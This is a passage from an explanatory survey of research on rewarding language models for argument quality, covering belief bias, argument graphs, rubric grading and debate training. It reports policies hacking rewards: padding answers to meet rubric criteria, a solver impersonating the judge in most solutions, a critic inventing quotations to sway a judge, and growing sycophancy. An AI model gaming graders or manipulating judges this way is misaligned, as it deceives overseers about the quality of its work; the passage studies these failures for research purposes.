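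Language models vary widely in how much of this bias they show. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 of them on 160 syllogisms. The best models were less than 2 percentage points more accurate when logic agreed with intuition than when the two conflicted. For weaker models, the gap was as large as 46.9 points.

A 2026 research competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11, made freedom from belief bias part of the score. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a description of one entry, explains how the organisers sorted arguments by validity and plausibility. They measured the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and between plausible and implausible ones, balancing each comparison for the other property. The average of the two differences is the content effect, CE, and the final score is

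score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Two of the four subtasks also required systems to pick out the premises that a conclusion needs.

Under the formula, even a small content effect lowers the score sharply. The system in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reached 100% accuracy with no content effect on three subtasks. On the fourth, which mixed distracting premises into arguments in many languages, its accuracy was 89.06%, but a content effect of 2.89 reduced its score to 37.78.

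The perfect results came from small language models trained on syllogisms generated by rules. Training can therefore remove belief bias within a narrow class of arguments. But traditional syllogisms have only 256 forms, and a model that has learned them may still misjudge an argument about accident statistics.

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) combines a neural model with formal verification, partly because earlier research had traced belief bias to particular components of language models. The solver checks only an argument's logical form, so the believability of the conclusion doesn't affect the result. The bias could still enter when the model translates the argument into formal logic, if it turns an invalid argument with a plausible conclusion into a valid one.

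### Arguments that new evidence can overturn

A more basic objection to formal checking is that validity is the wrong test for most real arguments. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever and a positive test is reasoning well, even though a second test could overturn the diagnosis. Philosophers call such arguments defeasible. A validity check would reject both the doctor's inference and P's, though the doctor's is much stronger.

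Validity also can't represent how Q weakens P. If a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when more are added. Q's comparison weakens the case for the new limit without contradicting either of P's facts, which can't happen to a valid inference. Ryu and colleagues' system handles this by stating P's hidden assumption as a premise, so that the comparison counts against that premise. But the strength of the argument then depends on how probable the premise is, which the solver can't determine.

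Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that logic benchmarks leave out much of ordinary reasoning, including ambiguity and implicit background knowledge. Formal checks are still useful for the parts of an answer that are meant to be deductive, such as arithmetic or applying a definition. They are also fair when an answer is stated with more certainty than its premises allow. P contains the claim that the 20% fall *proves* the limit works, so it should be held to the standard of proof. If the claim were only that the fall is some evidence, a validity check would not help decide how much.

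### Computing strength from a graph

An argument graph can represent degrees of support. Each argument is a node, and links show which other arguments it supports or attacks. Each node starts with a base score between 0 and 1 for the argument's strength when considered alone. A fixed rule then calculates its final strength from this score and the arguments linked to it.

One such rule is DF-QuAD, published by Rago and colleagues in 2016. It first combines the strengths of all the supporters of a node into a single force:

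force = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ)

The attackers are combined in the same way, and the force is 0 if there are none. If the node has base score τ, supporting force v⁺ and attacking force v⁻, its final strength is

- τ + (1 − τ)(v⁺ − v⁻) if the support is at least as strong as the attack
- τ − τ(v⁻ − v⁺) if the attack is stronger

Net support therefore moves the node part of the way towards 1, and net attack moves it part of the way towards 0.

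Suppose the claim that the new limit prevents accidents starts at 0.5, and the local fall in accidents supports it with a strength of 0.8. The claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Q's comparison attacks the argument from the local fall with a strength of 0.7, which reduces that argument's strength to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24. The claim then drops to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.62.

It matters which node the comparison attacks. If it attacked the claim directly, the result would be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.55, which is not very different. But if nobody had cited the local fall, the direct attack would push the claim down to 0.15, as though a fall in accidents elsewhere were evidence that this city's limit does *not* work. In the original graph, the comparison would have nothing to attack, and the claim would stay at 0.5. That is the better answer, and it agrees with the likelihood-ratio account,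 in which the comparison is relevant only once someone cites the local fall.

DF-QuAD would be easy to exploit as a reward because it combines supporting arguments as though each contributed something new. Five arguments with a strength of 0.3 each have a combined force of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, which is more than the accident figures provide. If all five make the same point in different words, the policy has raised its score without adding evidence. A developer would have to merge duplicates before applying the rule.

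### Learning the scores in the graph

In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) trained language models to supply both the arguments and their base scores. Their system is neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with a fixed symbolic rule. Given a claim, the language model Qwen3-8B writes short arguments for and against it, and a scorer built on the same model gives each argument a base score. The claim starts at 0.5, and DF-QuAD computes its final strength. The system labels the claim false at 1/3 or below, true at 2/3 or above, and uncertain in between. With the strengths in the speed-limit example, it would label the claim true (0.90) based on the fall in accidents alone, and uncertain (0.62) once the comparison is added.

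The scorer learned without any human ratings of individual arguments. It first learned to imitate the scores that the untrained model gave when prompted. It then trained on claims labelled true (1), uncertain (0.5) or false (0). The loss is the squared difference between the label's value and the claim's computed strength. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, training can adjust each base score through the formula. If a true claim comes out at 0.4, training raises the scores of its supporters and lowers those of its attackers.

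Some versions had the additional goals of giving paraphrases of an argument similar scores and scoring a stronger argument above a weaker one by a fixed margin. GPT-5 wrote the stronger and weaker arguments, and the team kept a set only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice ranked its arguments in the same order.

The model that writes the arguments was trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward is 100 if the claim's final strength gives the correct label, and it decreases steadily to −100 at the wrong end of the scale. For a true claim, a final strength of 0.5 earns 50 and a strength of 0 earns −100. The reward depends only on the claim's final strength and correct label, not on whether the arguments are sound.

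The team trained the system on 1,000 claims divided almost evenly among the three labels. One test set, TFU, had 750 claims with a similar balance. The other had 1,746 real-world claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. Most of those were false, so the team calculated accuracy for each label and averaged the three results. Random guessing would get about 33% on either set.

| System, all based on Qwen3-8B | TFU | AVeriTeC |
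|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label directly, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Predicts directly, trained to imitate correct labels | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Predicts directly, trained by reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Graph, every base score fixed at 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Graph, prompted base scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Graph, trained argument writer, prompted scores | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Graph, scores learned from labels on GPT-5's arguments | 67.7% | 46.0% |
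| Graph, scores learned from labels, rankings and paraphrases on Qwen's arguments | 59.0% | 47.1% |
| Graph, trained argument writer, scores learned from labels on GPT-5's arguments | 66.8% | 45.8% |

Learned base scores clearly worked better than prompted ones, but their advantage over direct prediction is doubtful. On TFU, the 95% confidence interval was 64.3% to 71.2% for the best graph system and 62.4% to 69.2% for the best direct predictor. On AVeriTeC, a direct predictor scored highest. When Freedman and colleagues repeated the main experiments with a Gemma model, learned scores again beat prompted ones, but direct prediction did better on both datasets.

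Training the argument writer added little, and combining the trained writer with a learned scorer gave no further gain, possibly because the scorer had never trained on the new writer's arguments.

The graph has an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. Its verdict follows from the listed arguments and scores, so a reader who thinks one score is too high can change it and recompute the result. An ordinary LLM judge's verdict isn't guaranteed to follow from its critique.

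A separate test suggests that the learned scores are not good measures of argument quality. The team measured how closely the scores matched the expected order of argument strength, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The prompted scores got 0.878, while the scorer with the best TFU accuracy in the table got 0.709, so training on labels had improved the verdicts but made the scores worse at ranking arguments. Adding the ranking and paraphrase goals to this scorer raised agreement to 0.921 but cut its TFU accuracy from 67.7% to 58.4%. A scorer with the same goals reached 68.0% when the team replaced DF-QuAD with a different rule, so the drop isn't inevitable. The expected order itself came from language models, so agreement with it is only a rough guide to quality.

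Because the scorer reads the claim along with each argument, it could estimate whether the claim is true and then give high scores to every argument on the correct side, including bad ones. Training on labels would reward this as much as judging the arguments carefully. The TFU set may offer another shortcut because its uncertain claims come from a different collection than its true and false ones, so topic or phrasing could reveal the label.

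The scoring prompt also combines an argument's truth and its relevance to the claim in a single score. A true but irrelevant argument could therefore get the same low score as a false but relevant one, and nobody could tell from the score which problem the argument had.

The same model writes both the supporting arguments and the counterarguments, and it can't search for evidence. It might suggest that accidents were falling everywhere, but it couldn't know that they fell by 18% in comparable cities. The graphs are also only one level deep, so such an objection would have to attack the claim directly. This risks treating the lack of a reason to believe the claim as a reason to reject it.

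### Grading the argument in a text

In *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation*, Rocha, Cozman and Villata (2026) grade the argument a text makes rather than predict whether its claim is true. They define minimal dialectical quality as a text's ability to support its main points with cogent arguments and to rebut counterarguments effectively "when these are present". In Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy, this falls between cogency and reasonableness. It goes beyond cogency by considering rebuttals, but it ignores rhetoric and doesn't require outside knowledge to decide whether the argument helps resolve the issue.

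Rocha and colleagues' system has three parts. The first extracts an essay's claims and premises, along with the support and attack links between them. The second rates the individual arguments on qualities such as cogency. The third applies a formal probabilistic reasoning method to the resulting graph to estimate how likely the essay is to meet the definition, then compares this estimate with a threshold. The researchers report that the measure aligns well with human judgements of essay quality.

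This system is closer to an evidence-aware reward model than a claim verifier is, because an essay can score well for defending its position even if the position is wrong. The cogency rating includes relevance, but the system does no fact-checking.

The definition also creates an incentive to leave out objections, because a text has to rebut only the counterarguments it mentions. P mentions none. An answer that raised the accident trend in other cities and rebutted it badly could score below one that never raised it, so a policy trained on this measure might learn to omit objections. P should still lose marks for insufficient premises, but that requires the part that rates cogency to detect that accidents could have fallen for some other reason, which P doesn't mention.

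A developer could remove this incentive by having a separate critic, with access to a search engine, add objections to the graph before scoring. If the critic found the figures for other cities, it would add them as an attack on P's accident argument, and the score of P's claim would drop from 0.90 to 0.62 even though P never mentions them. The policy could still gain by choosing arguments whose weaknesses the critic is unlikely to find.

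## What happens when argument quality is the reward

A developer can build a scorer that grades arguments reasonably well and still not know what a policy trained on it will learn. In the most direct test so far, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind rewarded a small language model for arguing well about moral dilemmas, on the premise that arguing better would make it judge better. The model became more decisive, but its moral judgement did not improve.

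### A model that judges its own arguments

The training dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted each dilemma and wrote its two conflicting duties in formal logic. A solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, since a compromise would let the policy avoid the choice. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The team paired each of the 156 with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, to make 780 prompts.

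For each prompt, the policy (a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 4 billion effective parameters) writes eight arguments from the assigned framework. The same model then judges them, comparing all 28 pairs once in each order and reasoning through the 15 qualities in Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy. It gives four verdicts on each pair, for logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality, but only the overall verdict affects the reward.

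Small models often change their verdict when the two arguments swap places, and the team counts such a reversal as a tie. The Bradley-Terry formula has no room for ties, so the team uses an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + ν e^(s_B)), with ν > 1

Here s is an argument's strength, and a larger ν makes ties more common. If two arguments are equally strong and ν is 2, each wins a third of the time and they tie in the remaining third.

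An argument's reward is its estimated strength minus a length penalty, which depends on how far its length exceeds the average of the eight arguments in its group. Training compares this reward with the average reward of the other seven. The penalty stops the policy from gaining by writing the longest argument in the group, but it can't prevent all eight from growing together, because adding 300 words to each leaves the penalties unchanged. The arguments grew from about 780 words to 1,078 during training.

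### How good the judge was

To validate the judge, the team gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments from IBM's collection, whose labels record whether people would use an argument in a speech. The judge saw each pair in both orders. It reached the same verdict both times on 66.5% of the pairs, and the other 33.5% counted as undecided. On the pairs it decided, it chose the argument that people preferred 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was only 55.0% where the human scores were close, but 93.3% where they were far apart. A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters was barely more accurate overall, at 80.4%, but left only 10.7% of pairs undecided.

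Since IBM's labels don't directly measure argument strength, the comparison with experts matters more. The larger model, used as a judge, agreed with each of the three Dagstuhl experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but it supplied none of the rewards.

On IBM's arguments, the small judge's overall verdicts matched its verdicts on rhetoric more often than its verdicts on logic, which raised the worry that it would mostly reward rhetoric. On the policy's own arguments, the overall verdicts matched its verdicts on dialectic most closely, then logic, then rhetoric. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same model gives all four verdicts and could score a confident tone as good logic.

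Training also changed the judge, because it shares the policy's weights. Its accuracy stayed at about 82% on pairs it decided both before and after training, but the share of pairs it left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

### More decisive, but no better at judging

The team then tested the policy on three sets of moral questions it had not trained on.

| Test | Before training | After training |
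|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous choices) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The third row measures sycophancy. Each conflict appears in an original and a flipped version, and a model that sides with the narrator both times is agreeing with the narrator regardless of who is right. Training barely changed sycophancy, while accuracy on fables fell by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). The policy's verdicts became more consistent but not more accurate.

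The figures for framing are less certain because each model scored its own answers. When the larger Gemma model rescored them, it flagged 54.3% of the answers from before training and 58.6% of those from after. The two scorers have very different thresholds, but the flagged share rose with both.

The policy learned to write shorter, simpler sentences that used "must" and "should" much more often and "because" less often. In a dilemma about state execution, an early answer explained that a person has unconditional worth *because* a person is a rational being capable of moral law. A later answer to the same dilemma said that "we must" move beyond sentimentality and calculations of benefit. The same shift occurred under all five ethical frameworks, so the policy had learned a way of delivering verdicts rather than a moral doctrine. Words like "might" also became more common, so the policy wasn't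 simply dropping its hedges.

The reward favoured this style directly. Within a group of eight arguments, those with more words expressing necessity tended to score higher, and the correlation with score was stronger for these words than for any other feature of the style.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the easiest premise available, the one in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but their training setup makes it plausible. Every prompt supplied the facts and a framework, with instructions to argue strictly within that framework, so questioning either would have added little to the reward. The user in the speed-limit example also supplies a premise, but the best response there is to question it.

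Prompting the untrained model had a similar effect. With four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, changed verdicts fell to 2.1% and sycophancy to 26.8%, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%.

No step in the training checked evidence. The solver tested whether two duties conflicted in the extracted version of a story, not whether that version was accurate. The judge assessed whether premises were credible, but it was given only the dilemma and the two arguments, and a reward model would need much more than that to take evidence into account.

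### Was it the quality reward or the self-judging?

The main run trained only the visible argument, not the hidden reasoning before it. One variation also trained the hidden reasoning, and a second replaced the novels with dilemmas written by a language model. Both variations kept nearly all of the gain in consistency, but their policies were about 4 points more sycophantic than the main run's.

The model-written dilemmas produced almost the same style, so nineteenth-century prose was not the cause. Training the hidden reasoning weakened the style and recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on fables, but it raised acceptance of the user's framing by a further 5.8 points.

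In all three runs, however, the policy judged itself. A model may favour arguments that resemble its own writing, and training could then amplify that preference. The team would have needed a run with a fixed judge, such as the larger Gemma model, to separate this from the effect of rewarding argument quality, but they did not do one. They also ran each version only once and on one size of model.

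No person graded the trained policy's arguments, so they may have improved even though its judgement didn't. The experiment also had no run that rewarded approval on the same dilemmas, so it can't show whether rewarding argument quality works better or worse than rewarding approval. It does show that a judge that agrees with people fairly well isn't always enough to teach sound judgement.

### Asking narrower questions

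A judge giving an overall verdict has to decide how much weight to give firmness relative to logic. A developer can instead ask separate yes-or-no questions. In *RLBFF*, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model this way from comments that more than 7,000 people had written about chatbot answers.

A language model turned each comment into criteria and verdicts, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The team discarded criteria whose quotations did not match the comment, criteria that an answer only partly met, and criteria that the answer's other commenters hadn't raised in some form. This reduced about 1.2 million criteria to 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority view agreed with the extracted verdict 88.9% of the time.

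The reward model learns to predict whether an answer meets a stated criterion, which the developer chooses when using the model. Bradley-Terry models don't allow this choice. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that their method can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data and scored 86.2% on RM-Bench, the test of substance against style.

A developer could therefore ask only whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and P's warmth would no longer officially count toward the score. But the score would still predict what commenters would say, and most of them had probably not checked any sources. The filters are also poorly suited to measuring argument strength. Support comes in degrees, and P's accident figures partly support its conclusion, but the team removed every "partly" answer. Requiring agreement also discards flaws that only one careful reader noticed, a drawback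 it shares with IBM's weighting of raters.

### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

Many developers now combine such criteria into a rubric and reward each answer according to the weighted share of criteria it meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways this can fail. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important.

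Both can happen in the speed-limit example. Suppose a rubric gives three points each for stating the size of the local fall, naming other possible causes, and making a comparison with other cities, plus one for not overstating the case. A padded version of P includes the 20% fall, a mention of the weather, and a remark that other cities have seen changes too, but still ends with the claim that the figures prove the limit works. A lenient grader counts the vague remark as a comparison and gives this version 9 out of 10. A strict grader doesn't, and gives it 6. Q includes the comparison and isn't overstated, but meets no other criterion, so it gets 4 from either grader. Stricter grading narrows the gap, but the worse argument still scores higher.

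Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three frontier models from different companies then regraded the answers. At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three models rejected.

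With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over time. The strong grader made far fewer mistakes, but both graders made the same kinds. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied what the criterion required, or covered a related topic instead of the specific claim. In about one in six mistakes, the answer contained the main claim but lacked the reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion required. This is especially damaging when scoring arguments because it gives credit for a conclusion without its support.

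The second failure remained even with good grading. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three frontier models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and relevance by 1.10.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the rubrics explains much of this. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% was on correctness or things to avoid. A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it could mislead. The policy responded by writing longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the team did not try changing the weights. Judges without a rubric preferred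 the untrained policy, but they may have biases of their own, so their preference doesn't prove that its answers were better and is weaker evidence than the rise in false claims.

The team also found a way to detect a failing grader without using a panel of stronger models. It had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the policy was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. When that likelihood stops rising, the policy has stopped learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's grades and peaked within 100 training steps of them. But it probably wouldn't reveal an incomplete rubric, because it measures progress towards the rubric.

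Other researchers have since worked on both the grader and the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge to see when a policy began to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy isn't always optimising the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defects in the rubric before training starts. Dropping criteria can't add a missing one, so a rubric with no criterion about other cities would need the kind of repair *RubricArmor* describes.

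### Adding an opponent

A critic can respond to flaws in an argument that a rubric writer didn't anticipate. This is the idea behind debate training, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models argue before a judge, and each earns reward by winning.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an early experiment with questions about stories that the judge could not read. As the models got better at winning debates, their debates became slightly but significantly more useful for finding the right answer. Training a single advocate worked less well. The judge didn't learn how strong the other answer was, couldn't compare the arguments side by side, and was easier to exploit when the advocate had no opponent. P is a single advocate like this, and Q contains what an opponent would have said.

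In those debates, the researchers assigned the answers that the models argued for, and half of them were wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose its own answers to competition mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.) In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that attacked each solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct and stayed fixed during training.

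The judge gave eight independent verdicts. If six of them accepted a solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team used the known correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

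The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. This gain of 2 points is small. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. When the judge worked alone, accuracy fell after the peak while reward kept rising. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment is valuable.

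Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Once training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks did not develop in the debate version, although the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

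Slower training may account for part of this difference. Kenton and colleagues trained debate at a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could delay reward hacking even if the critic's arguments were useless, though it is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, but the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This preliminary result is a bad sign for rewards based on pairwise comparison, like the one for moral arguments. In the other, the solver had to present its work in short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

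### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic's reward is highest when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is right. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to be an honest broker. It pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capital letters. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy with the weakened judge close to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply.

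None of this worked without a limit on the length of critiques. In early experiments without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. The team therefore penalised critiques that went over 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Kenton and colleagues now think that a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They also acknowledge that a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error.

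In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible. Allowing such a critic makes sense if false attacks fail more often against good answers than against bad ones. If a forceful enough attack defeats both equally often, the solver gains nothing by being right.

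Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues that seems to contradict the main result. Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics. The solver's accuracy rose, but reward hacking got worse because the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that this work used easier problems, most of which the starting policy could already solve.

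The solver can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose 90% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so it is right 78% of the time. If the critic's attacks cut both acceptance rates by 35 points, to 45% and 5%, the judge is right only 50% of the time. But a correct solution still earns 0.40 more than a wrong one on average, so training still pushes the solver towards correct solutions. Both experiments found that the critic tends to attack the judge's weaknesses, and they may therefore differ mainly in how well it succeeded.

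Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment with best-of-N selection in which rounds of criticism improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. In their own early tests, however, debates with an untrained critic did no better than the judge alone. The judge's ability also matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code, logic and mathematics and found that it beat a single advocate only when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability.

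### From mathematics to contested claims

Mathematics lets researchers detect reward hacking that they would otherwise miss. The tricks they find, such as impersonating the judge and writing in capitals, probably work in other subjects too, because they don't depend on the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than skill at solving them, perhaps because a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes whatever the question. A policy that learned such tricks on one set of disputes would likely use them on others.

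The benefit of a critic is less likely to carry over to contested empirical claims. If a critic says that the third line of a solution contains an error, even a weak judge can often check that line. A judge who sees only the debate can't check Q's figures from other cities, so for claims like these the judge would need to check the critic's sources as strictly as the policy's.

The mathematics experiment also measured something narrower than argument quality, because the judge decided only whether the final answer was correct. A solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning could still earn full marks.

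Progress is harder to measure on moral arguments, because there may be no agreed answer. Kenton and colleagues expect a language model to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from plausible or sycophantic reasoning when there is no objective answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, frontier judges reversed their preference when the rubric was removed, and in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' study, the two judges differed tenfold in how often they found that an answer accepted the user's framing. A stronger judge can expose tricks that work only on the weaker one, but if both favor the same confident tone, the training score and the stronger judge's score will rise together.
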